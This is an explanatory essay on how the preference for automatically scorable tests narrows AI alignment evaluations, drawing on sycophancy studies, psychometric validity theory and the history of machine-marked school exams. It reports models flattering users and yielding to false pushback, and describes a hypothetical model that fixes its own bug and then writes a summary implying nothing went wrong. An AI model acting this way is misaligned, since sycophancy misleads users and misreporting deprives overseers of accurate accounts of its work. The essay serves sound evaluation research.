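# How automatic gradability narrows what AI alignment evaluations measure

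## What is an alignment evaluation, and what makes one automatically gradable?

An alignment evaluation is a test of whether an AI system behaves as the people who build and use it intend. The tester gives the system, for example, a question, a conversation or a piece of work, and checks things like whether it admits an error or treats two job applicants alike. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes the aim as AI that matches human values and follows human intent. That aim covers nearly everything one might want from a machine, so evaluators test narrower qualities such as honesty, fairness or respect for limits.

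Companies use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to ship with it. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a developer who calls a new model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on a set of tests someone built. Besides fixed tests for known risks, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of models in training and in use, and adversarial audits, in which investigators try to provoke bad behaviour.

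Many of the fixed tests measure behaviour that a program can score without anyone reading the responses. Favouring such behaviour may leave important parts of alignment unmeasured.

### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). Alignment is mostly about propensities. For example, a sycophantic model, which tends to tell users what they want to hear, may be able to spot the flaw in a business plan and still call the plan excellent.

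One correct proof shows that a model can prove a theorem, but one honest answer is weak evidence of honesty, because a propensity is a matter of how often and in what circumstances a model behaves a certain way. Asking the model is also unreliable, since a sycophantic model asked whether it flatters people may give whatever answer seems welcome. The tester therefore has to observe behaviour across many situations. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests built on realistic scenarios detect many propensities better, and criticises the common "what would you do" question, in which nothing is at stake. Capability scores are no substitute either. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely decoupled from safety.

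Propensities also need different mathematics from abilities. In the standard model of test-taking, the probability of success on a question is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the probability of success. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)), where θ is now the strength of the propensity. They rescale the product so that it peaks at 1 midway between the limits b₁ and b₂, which means a model must be neither too far below b₁ nor too far above b₂ to be likely to succeed. This fits sycophancy well, because a model fails if it yields to every objection and also if it never yields, even to a user who has just given a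 proof.

In practice, it is hard to distinguish flattery from inability. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) had a scripted user push a wrong answer to a hard logic puzzle for three turns. Models ended up accepting the answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not solve, compared with 3.5% for puzzles they could solve. Much of what looked like flattery came from models that could not tell the answer was wrong.

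### The parts of an evaluation

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide a test into four parts: phenomenon, task, metric and claim. Their example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. The claim is whatever researchers then conclude about the model, and it can go beyond what the other three parts support. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally sound as a test of school mathematics, but ask for more care when people read it as a test of general logical reasoning.

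Psychologists call the phenomenon a construct, a quality that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. For sycophancy, the construct is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The task might be to answer a question after the user has revealed an opinion, the metric might be the share of answers that match that opinion, and the claim might be that one model is less sycophantic than another. Scoring is part of the metric, but it also limits the task, because a program can only score answers it can read. Bean and colleagues write that multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but models can game them and they rarely resemble real use, while free text is more realistic but costs more to evaluate.

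### Five ways to score

Automatic gradability is the degree to which a fixed procedure can score a response without a person's judgement. It is never complete, because someone had to use judgement earlier to write the answer key or the grading instructions.

| Scoring method | What it needs | Rough cost | Responses it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | A stored correct or desired answer for every question | High to write, almost nothing to apply | A choice among options, a number, a few words |
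| Keyword rule | A list of phrases, tuned against sample replies | Some hand work, then almost nothing | Free text with predictable wording |
| Outcome check | A task whose result a program can inspect | Engineering for each task, plus computing time | Code, actions, final answers |
| Model grader | A rubric, a capable language model, and human-marked samples to check it against | At least one model call per response | Free text, long conversations, records of actions |
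| Human judge | Competent readers, instructions, access to the whole record | Minutes to weeks of paid time per case | Anything a person can follow |

An automatically gradable evaluation takes little work to apply, though it may take a lot to build. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, took eight people about two person-years to build, and that an Anthropic engineer then spent a full week getting it to run. After that, grading another thousand answers takes almost no extra work, whereas a human judge has more to do with every response.

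### One construct, five tests

The simplest sycophancy test is a two-option question. The user describes a background and some beliefs, presents an argument about politics, say, and asks which of two positions the model supports. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran a well-known test of this sort and counted the share of answers that matched the user's view. The score records the match and nothing else. A model that would have given the same answer to any user gets the same mark as one that copied. The researchers also filtered out replies that reached no clear conclusion, so a reply that laid out both sides and declined to choose, arguably the least sycophantic one available, drops out of the score. (They used a language model to read off which side each reply took. That is close to clerical work, and the scoring is still in essence a comparison with a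 stored answer.)

A keyword rule can grade some free text, but it detects wording, not what the wording does. A rule that measured flattery by counting phrases such as "you're absolutely right" or "what a great idea" would flag "You're absolutely right that the deadline is tight, but the data don't support this" and miss a reply that quietly dropped a sound objection. *MT-PingEval* (2026) uses phrase rules for a task that suits them. Its two players each see a different chess position from the same game, and the rules detect when a player proposes which position came earlier by looking for combinations like "my board" and "came first". The researchers built the rules by reading sample dialogues until they had covered every case they could find. To detect sycophancy in the same dialogues, they used a model grader instructed not to count mere coordination or consistent factual agreement.

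In an outcome check, the model answers a mathematical or medical question, the user objects, and the evaluator records whether the model has switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues used four escalating objections, from a bare contradiction to an objection with a citation. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) applies the same idea to false medical claims, and its multi-turn score counts only trials in which the first answer was correct. For arithmetic, a short program could compare the numbers in the two replies with the answer key. But models reply in prose and can word the same answer in many ways. Both studies used a language model to judge which answers were correct.

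Unlike the two-option question, this version records a real change of behaviour. But it ignores everything else in the reply, including praise and tone, and it requires a right answer. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that counting every changed answer mixes justified updates with giving in. An answer key can separate the two for arithmetic, but not for advice about a marriage. This matters because how often models yield varies widely with the subject. In the experiment by Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, models gave up well-established facts in 1.3% of conversations and endorsed the user's preferred personal choice in 77.0%. The rate for hard puzzles, which do have a key, was 29.7%, so a key does not guarantee a low rate. Nor is going along with someone's personal choice always a fault, and a count cannot determine whether it is.

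FIGS tests for sycophancy by grading conversations. A language model plays a user with a backstory and a plan, and talks with the tested model for ten turns. A second model then reads the transcript, scores it from 1 to 4 for sycophancy, and lists which rules the tested model broke. The rules require the tested model to keep its position when the user merely insists, but to change it when the user brings real evidence. They also prohibit inflated praise and burying the main objection among minor edits. FIGS separately scores whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings, because a model can stop flattering by turning cold, and Pulipaka and colleagues do not want to count that as pure progress. This test comes far closer to what people mean by sycophancy, but it misses whatever the rubric leaves out or the grader fails to notice, along with anything that takes longer than ten turns to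 develop.

Some alignment evaluations require a person to read a long collaboration. Suppose a doctoral student works on a paper with a model for a month, and an experienced researcher then reads the entire record. The researcher might notice that the model raised a serious doubt about the sample in the first week, softened it in the second after the student got annoyed, and then helped write an abstract that left it out. The researcher can record this pattern and explain why it matters, even if no single reply looks sycophantic. But such reviews are hard to scale and compare, because another reader might weigh the same record differently and the next student's project will be very different. They also require access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes what a non-profit laboratory negotiated to examine a company's alignment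 tests: six weeks on site, privileged access to a handful of models and their raw written reasoning, and a large number of transcripts.

The choice among these tests can change the conclusion. Yang, Zehr and colleagues put three families of open models through the two-option test, the pushback test, and a third test in which a model graded open-ended advice. The three scores count different things, so the direction of change on each test is better evidence than the gaps between tests. SmolLM3, a small open model, scored 65.9% on the pushback test after its first stage of training and 42.6% once training was finished. Over the same period, its two-option score rose from 71.4% to 91.7% and its advice score from 41.2% to 74.5%. The other two families moved in the same directions. Models fresh from the first stage are poor at conversation, and the researchers had to filter out incoherent replies,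 so some of the fall may reflect better conversational skill. Still, someone who ran only the pushback test would report that training had made these models less sycophantic, while someone who ran only one of the other tests would report the opposite.

### Cheap, consistent, and about the right thing

Reliability is the consistency of a score across repeated tests, tasks or graders. In classical test theory, the textbook account in psychology, an observed score is X = T + E, where E is random error and T is the average score the test-taker would get over endless repetitions. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from T, or Var(T)/Var(X). Because T is an average on this particular test, it includes any bias in the test. A test that consistently measures the wrong thing can therefore be perfectly reliable.

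An evaluation that is easy to score automatically can still give unreliable results. An answer key always gives the same answer the same mark, yet Anthropic found in 2023 that relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space, could shift accuracy on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, by about 5%. Model graders vary widely in reliability. The two that Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used agreed on at least 95.7% of replies for every model tested, and three human annotators agreed with their consensus on 118 of 120 samples. The main analysis excludes the replies on which the graders disagreed, which are probably the ambiguous ones. Romero and colleagues set a finer task. One model wrote questions aimed at a particular range on a seven-point scale, and another had to identify the range. The second model got both ends exactly right for 30.5% of questions and came within one point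 at both ends for 83.2%. Human experts also disagree with each other. When pairs of reviewers coded the same benchmarks for Bean and colleagues, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

An evaluation is valid if its score measures what it is meant to measure. A test can be inexpensive and consistent without being valid. Anthropic once got a bias score of 0 on BBQ, which is supposed to mean no bias, but the models were not answering the questions. Anthropic took the score as good news until one of the test's developers asked whether they were. The forum post *Thinking about propensity evaluations* describes a subtler problem, which is that tests labeled as honesty tests measure truthfulness, or whether statements are true. A model that learns more facts will do better on such a test without becoming any more willing to say what it believes.

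Despite these hazards, there are good reasons to score automatically, and the strongest is the number of conversations an evaluation can require. If one model flatters in 2% of conversations and another in 3%, an evaluator needs roughly 2,000 independent conversations with each model for the difference to reach twice its standard error. A human reader spending ten minutes on each conversation would need about 670 hours. *Why LLMs Give In* covers 1.2 million trials, all graded by a single model. Automatic scoring also lets researchers repeat a test, as Yang, Zehr and colleagues did at every stage of training, and put many models through the same questions. NIST, the US standards institute, used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to estimate the uncertainty in such scores. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice, NIST recommends automated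 tests particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, and acknowledges that these tests cannot meet every goal an evaluator might have.

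## How could a preference for gradable behaviour leave part of alignment unmeasured?

An answer key for honesty can cover thousands of factual questions, but honesty also includes volunteering an unwelcome fact or admitting that earlier advice was bad. If most evaluators test only what a key can score, they will produce many scores labelled "honesty" without measuring those parts of it. Psychologists and educational testers have debated this kind of problem since the 1950s, and their theory of validity offers fairly exact ways to describe it and to check whether it has happened.

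### Measuring something nobody can see

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, ask how to validate a measure of a construct when there is nothing good enough to check it against. An employer can check a test of manual skill against factory output, but there is no comparable record of how honest people are.

Cronbach and Meehl propose collecting many partial checks. They imagine a test, X, meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. But X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The tester then finds that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how badly people think under painful electric shocks, but hardly at all with vocational aims or social class. Unlike a theory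 of ambition, a theory of anxiety predicts this whole pattern. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of predicted relations a nomological network.

People who accept different networks will disagree about what the test measures. Suppose one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. The same can happen with a test of honesty, since a developer may take honesty to mean not asserting falsehoods, while a user expects to hear bad news without having to ask.

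Cronbach and Meehl also give a good reason not to treat human judgement as the final standard. People first judged temperature by touch. The height of a mercury column does not resemble heat, but its readings roughly agreed with touch, different observers read it alike, and it made other regularities neater (samples of the same material turned out to melt at nearly the same reading). People now trust the thermometer over touch. An automatic score could replace human judgement in the same way, but being easy to read would not be enough, since people came to trust the thermometer because it fitted the other known facts better than touch did.

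### Separating honesty from the honesty test

Two scores can agree because they reflect the same quality or because they come from the same kind of test. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. To separate the two, a tester measures at least two traits, each with at least two methods, and tabulates all the correlations. One of their examples uses data from 1934 on schoolchildren, whose classmates rated them and who also took a word-association test. Here are the results for courtesy and honesty, with reliabilities in brackets:

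| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, classmates | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, classmates | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The two honesty scores correlate at only 0.12, though they would correlate strongly if both methods measured honesty. Their correlation should also be higher than the correlations between honesty by one method and courtesy by the other, one of which is 0.14, and higher than the correlation between honesty and courtesy within a single method, which reaches 0.74 for the classmates' ratings. Campbell and Fiske's remaining requirement is that traits relate to each other in the same pattern across methods. The word test's unreliability only partly explains the low correlation between the honesty scores,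 because two measures of exactly the same trait could still have correlated at about 0.55 with these reliabilities. The children probably had a general impression of who was nice and rated everything accordingly, which psychologists call a halo effect.

An evaluator could make the same table for AI systems by scoring honesty and fairness with both answer keys and human readers. If the answer-key scores for honesty tracked the answer-key scores for fairness more closely than they tracked the readers' scores for honesty, much of the "honesty" score would come from how models handle questions with answer keys. Scores from readers and model graders would need the same scrutiny, because these graders may rate a reply as both honest and fair when it is merely fluent.

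The table also shows why agreement among several multiple-choice honesty tests only weakly supports any of them. Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability, and require evidence of validity to come from methods that differ as much as possible. However, *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, which proposes an updated version of the matrix, reports that the complex statistical models built on the original often fail to reach a solution, and that researchers disagree about which model to use.

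### Too narrow, too broad, or both

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick divides threats to the validity of a score into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation means the test is too narrow and leaves out important facets of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means the test is too broad, so something other than the construct affects the scores. He thinks both are present in every assessment.

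Things a test isn't meant to measure can raise or lower its scores. A science test that demands a lot of reading is harder for poor readers, however much science they know. A reading test is too easy for a pupil who already knows the passage. An AI model could likewise lose marks on a fairness test because it formats its answers oddly, or gain them because the questions were in its training data.

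A tester can sometimes estimate the minimum share of a test's variance that comes from something other than the trait it is meant to measure. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variance in the scores is unrelated to creativity. The same calculation would work for an honesty test that rewards models for knowing more facts.

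A preference for gradable behaviour tends to make a test more reliable while narrowing what it covers. A fixed answer key removes the irrelevant variance between lenient and strict graders, but it also restricts the test to behaviour that a key can handle. Because reliability is much easier to calculate than coverage, the change can look like plain improvement.

Messick lists six aspects of validity that a tester should be ready to defend. The examples on the right apply them to the sycophancy test in which a scripted user objects to the model's answer.

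| Aspect | What the evaluator should show | In a scripted-objection test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The tasks cover the important parts of the construct | The test includes advice and praise as well as facts |
| Substantive | Test-takers really use the processes that the theory supposes | Models yield to please the user, and not because they cannot tell who is right |
| Structural | The scoring combines the parts as the construct does | Firmness about arithmetic does not cancel out flattery about a business plan |
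| Generalisability | Results hold for other tasks, settings and groups | New questions and other languages give a similar ranking |
| External | Scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts | Models that yield less here also flatter less in ordinary use |
| Consequential | Any harm from using the test does not come from a fault in the test | Training against the score does not make models stubborn |

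Messick regards these as parts of one judgement, so strong evidence on some can make up for a gap elsewhere, provided the tester can defend the gap. He includes consequences because faults in a test can hurt people, for example when someone scores badly because the test left out what they are good at. Testers are responsible for such measurement problems, but unwelcome results from a valid test are a policy problem for society.

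Realistic tasks can also leave part of alignment unmeasured, because they take so long that a tester can run only a few. Messick describes a conflict between examining one task in depth and covering enough of the domain to generalise.

### From a reply to a release decision

US professional standards for testing define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for their proposed uses (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). That definition covers both what a score means and how people use it. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turns it into a procedure. The tester writes out the argument that leads from the responses to the final claim, then checks whether each inference is plausible.

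Kane's argument has four steps. Scoring turns a response into a mark, for example by recording that the model dropped a correct answer when the user objected. Generalisation uses those marks to estimate how the model would do on all questions of the same kind. Extrapolation goes from the test to behaviour outside it, such as what the model tells a user who is determined to quit a good job. The last step is a decision, such as releasing the model.

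Automatic scoring mostly helps with the first two steps and helps very little with extrapolation. Another ten thousand arithmetic questions would narrow the error bars on the arithmetic result but add almost no evidence about career advice. A small published margin of error can therefore make readers overconfident, because it usually covers only generalisation.

A narrow test can still be a good one. Kane holds that more ambitious claims need more support but also tend to be more useful. The claim "this model abandons correct sums in 40% of trials" needs little support beyond the trials. "This model is sycophantic" needs much more, and "this model is safe to offer as a counsellor" needs more still. Evidence for an interpretation of a test result does not by itself justify a particular use of that result, and the interpretation may still be sound even if the use is bad.

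### The causal objection

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* (2004) that validity is much simpler than this. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. How people use the results does not affect the test's validity. Correlation between the attribute and the results is not enough, because a bathroom scale does not measure height even though tall people tend to be heavy.

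Others have taken up parts of the objection. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that testers have used the word "validity" for two incompatible concerns, whether a score means what they think it means and whether they should use it as they propose. In *Rethinking psychological measurement*, Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues defend a causal concept of validity that applies only to measurement.

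The objection changes how we describe the fault in a narrow test. In Messick's terms, a sycophancy test made up entirely of arithmetic underrepresents sycophancy. In causal terms, it may be a perfectly valid test of how easily a model abandons correct answers to sums, but mislabelled. The practical advice is much the same, which is to relabel or widen the test, but under the causal account a high correlation with sycophancy in general would not justify the label.

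It also raises the question of whether alignment is a single attribute. Perhaps one underlying disposition makes a model honest, fair and respectful of limits, in which case a good test of any of these also gives information about the others. Or "alignment" may be a name for a bundle of qualities that people happen to want, much as socioeconomic status combines income and schooling. Nobody can measure a bundle by measuring one of its members, however well the members correlate. Until someone shows otherwise, the bundle seems the safer assumption, because under it evaluators can't count a facet as covered without testing it.

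The causal view also suggests an experiment that is rarely possible with people. Researchers can try to train copies of a model that differ mainly in how readily they volunteer bad news, then give each copy the same honesty test. If the score stays the same across the copies, the test doesn't measure that facet of honesty, whatever its scores correlate with. The broader definition is still more useful for release decisions, because someone has to defend the decision as well as the measurement.

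### Where the narrowing gets in

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply measurement theory to generative AI. They separate the background concept, which is everything people understand by a word, from the systematised concept, which is an explicit definition tied to things one can observe. The measurement instruments come next, followed by the measurements. In one of their examples, which concerns text that demeans social groups, the evaluator chooses some groups and lists patterns of language to look for, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. The evaluator then writes instructions for annotators, who count the patterns.

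Critics can now say exactly what they object to. One might complain that the definition leaves out slurs or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". Another might find a bug that drops one of the patterns from the total. Criticising the definition takes no technical knowledge, so members of the groups concerned can do it.

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go from a broad concept to a measurement instrument without explicitly defining the concept. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to rely on their own, possibly conflicting, ideas about matters such as whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype.

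Wallach and colleagues also mention that cost and feasibility lead evaluators to revise the definition. They present this as a normal part of the work, and it often is, but it can also hide narrowing. Suppose a team defines honesty as not misleading people, discovers that misleading emphasis is expensive to score, and changes the definition to "makes no false statements". The finished test matches the new definition, so a reviewer would find what was lost only by comparing the test with the original idea. *Position* argues from examples and does not count how often this happens.

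Narrowing can take three routes, which are easiest to see with a single facet of honesty, admitting an error.

An evaluator can omit a facet of alignment entirely. For example, an honesty suite made up of factual questions may never give a model the chance to admit a mistake it has made.

To make a facet of alignment easier to grade, an evaluator may test it in a form that changes it. A multiple-choice question might describe a programmer who finds a bug in work already delivered, and ask whether to tell the client. Almost any competent model can pick the respectable answer. In real work, the model would have to notice the bug and decide to bring it up without being asked.

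In **thin scoring**, the evaluator collects a rich response but scores only a small part of it. For example, a model might do a programming job, find and fix its own bug, and then write a summary that implies nothing went wrong. A program runs the software tests and records a pass without scoring the misleading summary.

Omission, alteration and thin scoring correspond fairly well to Messick's content, substantive and structural aspects of validity, and each needs a different fix. Omission requires a new test, and alteration requires a new response format. Alteration often also adds irrelevant variance, because a multiple-choice score depends partly on how the model handles lettered options. Thin scoring is the easiest to fix if the evaluator has kept the transcripts, since someone can score them again.

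Even when an evaluation tests many behaviours, combining the results into a single score can hide a weakness in one of them. Messick gives the example of an algebra placement test, where a total score lets strength in some skills make up for weakness in others. Similarly, a model that always passes on ten facets of honesty and always fails on the eleventh would average 91% across the facets. It would fail if the evaluation required a minimum score on each facet.

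### How to tell whether gradability is the cause

Even if a survey found that alignment tests cover gradable facets far better than the rest, that would not be enough to show that gradability was the cause. Behaviour that a program can score also tends to be easy to define, easy to provoke with a short prompt and easy for people to agree about, and evaluators might prefer it for any of those reasons. They might also be reusing existing datasets.

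The clearest answer would come from an experiment. Researchers could give many test designers the same description of honesty and the same budget, but require a randomly chosen half to have a program do all the scoring. Judges who did not know which group had designed each test would then check which facets of honesty it covered, using a list drawn up in advance. If the restricted group covered fewer facets, the restriction caused the difference, at least for those designers and for tests of honesty.

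Changes in the cost of scoring offer weaker but more natural evidence. Model graders have made free text much cheaper to score, but have reduced the cost less for behaviour that unfolds over months. If cost drives coverage, tests of free-text behaviour should have multiplied once the graders were good enough, with no similar growth in tests of the longer-term behaviour. But models also got better at long conversations over the same period, which gave evaluators another reason to test those conversations. Design records would help, since a note that a team dropped an item because it was too expensive to score is more informative than a count of finished tests.

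Alteration and thin scoring are easier to study directly. For alteration, researchers can present the same situation to the same models and change only the response format. For thin scoring, they can apply a fuller rubric to the same responses, so that any change in the ranking must come from the scoring. Neither comparison proves that the richer version is better. A free-text score might differ from a multiple-choice score because it measures honesty more fully, or because it rewards good writing. Researchers need outside evidence, such as how the models behave in use, to tell which.

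Even when narrowing occurs, it can do little harm. If models that do well on the gradable facets do equally well on the others, a narrow test will still rank them correctly, much as school tests in different formats can rank pupils the same way. How reassuring this is depends on how the score is used.

### A model with two facets

Let honesty consist of two facets. G is sticking to the facts under questioning, which a program can grade. H is volunteering unwelcome information, which it cannot. Across a population of existing models, each facet has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. Honesty is the sum of the two, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 as well:

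C = (G + H) / √(2 + 2ρ)

The divisor is the standard deviation of G + H, whose variance is 1 + 1 + 2ρ. Now take a perfect test of G, with no random error at all. Its correlation with honesty is

(1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2)

That comes to 0.95 when ρ = 0.8 and 0.77 when ρ = 0.2. Most testers would be very pleased with 0.95, even though the test contains nothing about H.

Next, suppose developers train a model until its G rises by one standard deviation, while its H stays the same. Only one term of the sum has changed, so honesty rises by 1/√(2 + 2ρ).

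| Correlation between G and H (ρ) | Gain in honesty that the old correlation predicts | Actual gain | Share of the predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 56% |

The prediction is too high because it relies on the correlation between G and H among existing models. With ρ = 0.8, a model one standard deviation above average on G is, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above average on H. The forecast of 0.95 includes this gain in H, but the developers did not improve H, so honesty rose by only 0.53.

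In general, the actual gain is 1/(1 + ρ) of the predicted gain. The shortfall is therefore larger for the test that seemed the better proxy for honesty, because more of its apparent predictive power came from a facet it didn't measure.

The high correlation is informative for a customer choosing among the original models, who can expect a model that scores one standard deviation higher to be 0.95 standard deviations more honest. But once the score becomes a target, developers can raise it without whatever used to make G and H rise together. Checking the correlation again may not reveal this, so someone has to measure H itself. If every developer raises G by the same amount, the correlation will still be 0.95, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

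The model assumes that H stays constant, but it might not. If the same disposition underlies both facets, training on G could raise H too and produce most of the predicted gain. Training could also lower H, for instance by teaching an AI to say only what it can easily defend. If H fell by more than G rose, the AI would become less honest overall while its score improved.

The score can also rise without any real change in G. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the example of coaching for intelligence tests. A test that responds to coaching is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching improves pupils' intellectual work at school, but a poor one if it improves only their test-taking. The equivalent check for AI is to train on the score and then measure behaviour that the training did not target. The results may well differ from one facet to another.

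## Why did machine-marked tests spread, and what happened to teaching?

For about a century, American schools have taught towards scores that are cheap to produce. Machine marking spread there partly because it fixed a real fault in human marking, where the same paper could pass or fail depending on who read it.

### Marks that depended on the marker

In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of two English papers to 200 high schools for teachers to mark. As Brimi (2011) recounts in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, Starch and Elliott analysed 142 responses and found that marks for the same paper could differ by 35 or 40 points out of 100. Twenty-two teachers failed a paper that the pupil's own teacher had passed. Whether a school set its pass mark at 70 or 75 made little difference to the median marks.

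When Starch and Elliott repeated the exercise in 1913, teachers disagreed more about a mathematics exam than they had about the English papers, and still more about a history exam. According to *What We Know About Grading*, teachers disagreed about a single mathematics answer roughly as much as about the whole exam. Starch and Elliott blamed the examiner and the method of examination for the disagreement, rather than the subject.

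Modern training doesn't necessarily make markers agree. Brimi asked 90 teachers from one district to mark the same essay after at least 18 hours of training on a shared list of writing traits. The 73 who used a 100-point scale gave it scores from 50 to 96. However, the essay argued for banning abortion, which may have swayed some markers, and the teachers decided for themselves how much each trait should count.

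Under tighter supervision, people marked written answers very consistently. A letter in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Letters to the Editor* reports on papers from 1921 for the College Board, which ran common entrance exams for American colleges. Marks from different readers correlated at 0.986 in algebra and 0.956 in geometry, though correlations can be this high even if one reader always gives ten marks fewer than another. The readers had the same instructions, worked together for several days under supervisors, and read borderline papers twice. Written answers could therefore be marked reliably, but this took organisation that an ordinary school could hardly provide for its weekly tests.

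### Leaving the marker nothing to decide

Frederick Kelly, an educator in Kansas, wrote his 1914 dissertation on how much teachers' marks vary, as Davidson notes in *A Short History of Standardised Tests*. His solution was a reading test on which pupils wrote nothing and a marker could check the answers at a glance. One question listed a cow, a tiger, a rat and a wolf, and told the pupil to draw a line around each animal that is useful on a farm. Hack Education's *Multiple Choice Testing Machines* (2015) quotes a description of Kelly's rule that every answer had to be wholly right or wholly wrong, with no room for interpretation. The rule removed disagreement between markers by excluding any question that left room for it.

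Schools also had far more pupils to test. Secondary enrolment had grown from 200,000 in 1890 to more than 1.5 million, according to The Japan Times' *Model T Testing in the Internet Age* (2011), which also cites a wartime teacher shortage as a cause. The shortage may have helped the format spread, but it can't explain Kelly's invention, which came before the United States entered the First World War in 1917.

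The US Army ran the first mass trial of multiple-choice tests during the First World War, when it wanted to sort recruits quickly. *Lessons From the Past* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1992) describes how psychologists built and tried out an intelligence test in less than a month. They gave it to just under two million men, in an Alpha version for those who could read and a Beta version for those who could not. Because the Alpha used multiple-choice questions, clerks could mark it by laying a stencil over the answers. The correlation with officers' ratings of the men was in the low 0.60s for Alpha scores and in the 0.50s for Beta scores. Army personnel criticised the tests, and the Army stopped using them in peacetime.

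In 1922, two testers boasted that most tests on the market required no written answers unless they measured handwriting. Critics complained that the new questions rewarded memorisation and guessing, but this did little to slow the tests' spread. By 1932, three-quarters of 150 large city school systems were using group intelligence tests to sort pupils by ability, according to *Retrospective on educational testing and assessment in the 20th century* (Clarke, Madaus and colleagues, 2000).

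Machines then replaced the clerks. In 1931 Reynold Johnson, a high-school teacher in Michigan, found a way to score tests by detecting pencil marks electrically, since graphite conducts. IBM bought the method and hired him, and he created the IBM 805 scoring machine in 1937, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Reynold (Rey) B. Johnson*. As the IT History Society describes it, the machine pressed 750 electrical contacts against an answer sheet, enough for 150 five-choice questions. Each pencil mark let through one unit of current. A scoring key separated the right positions from the wrong ones, so the machine could count right and wrong answers by measuring the total current from each group, but it could not score a written sentence.

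After 1945, testing became cheap enough to cover whole states. Clarke and colleagues report that the high-speed scanner of 1955 let a state test every pupil for two or three dollars each and get the results within a month. By one estimate, Americans took 100 million commercially published tests in 1961, or nearly three per schoolchild. The number of states with their own mandatory assessment programmes rose from one in 1960 to 35 in 1985.

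In *Lessons From the Past*, Clarke and colleagues trace the demand for testing to public dissatisfaction with schools, new laws, growing bureaucracy, and a shift from counting what schools spent to measuring what pupils learned, rather than to the scanner. Policymakers wanted to test everyone, and machine-marked tests were the affordable way to do it. The College Board had dropped its essay exams completely by the late 1940s, partly because studies found that the mostly multiple-choice SAT predicted college performance just as well. That finding is about how well tests rank pupils, and it doesn't show what happens when schools start preparing pupils for them.

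### Frederiksen and the gunner's mates

Norman Frederiksen worked for Educational Testing Service, the company that administers the SAT. People usually call a test biased when it is unfair to some group of test-takers. Frederiksen (1981), in *The Real Test Bias*, worried about a bias against teaching whatever the test left out. His argument goes like this:

1. Multiple-choice tests are cheaper than tests that ask pupils to construct an answer, and have nearly driven them out.
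2. Authorities judge schools by the tests that remain, which puts pressure on schools to raise the scores.
3. If those tests omit some of the skills that schools ought to teach, schools have a reason to neglect those skills.
4. The neglected skills are not a random selection. The format matters little for basic skills, but it does matter for complex problem-solving.

Frederiksen concluded that the usual test formats seem to encourage the teaching of crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and practised skills) and discourage teaching that might develop fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems). He answered the objection about cost by arguing that some of the money spent on a slower test is spending on teaching if pupils learn from the practice and feedback it provides.

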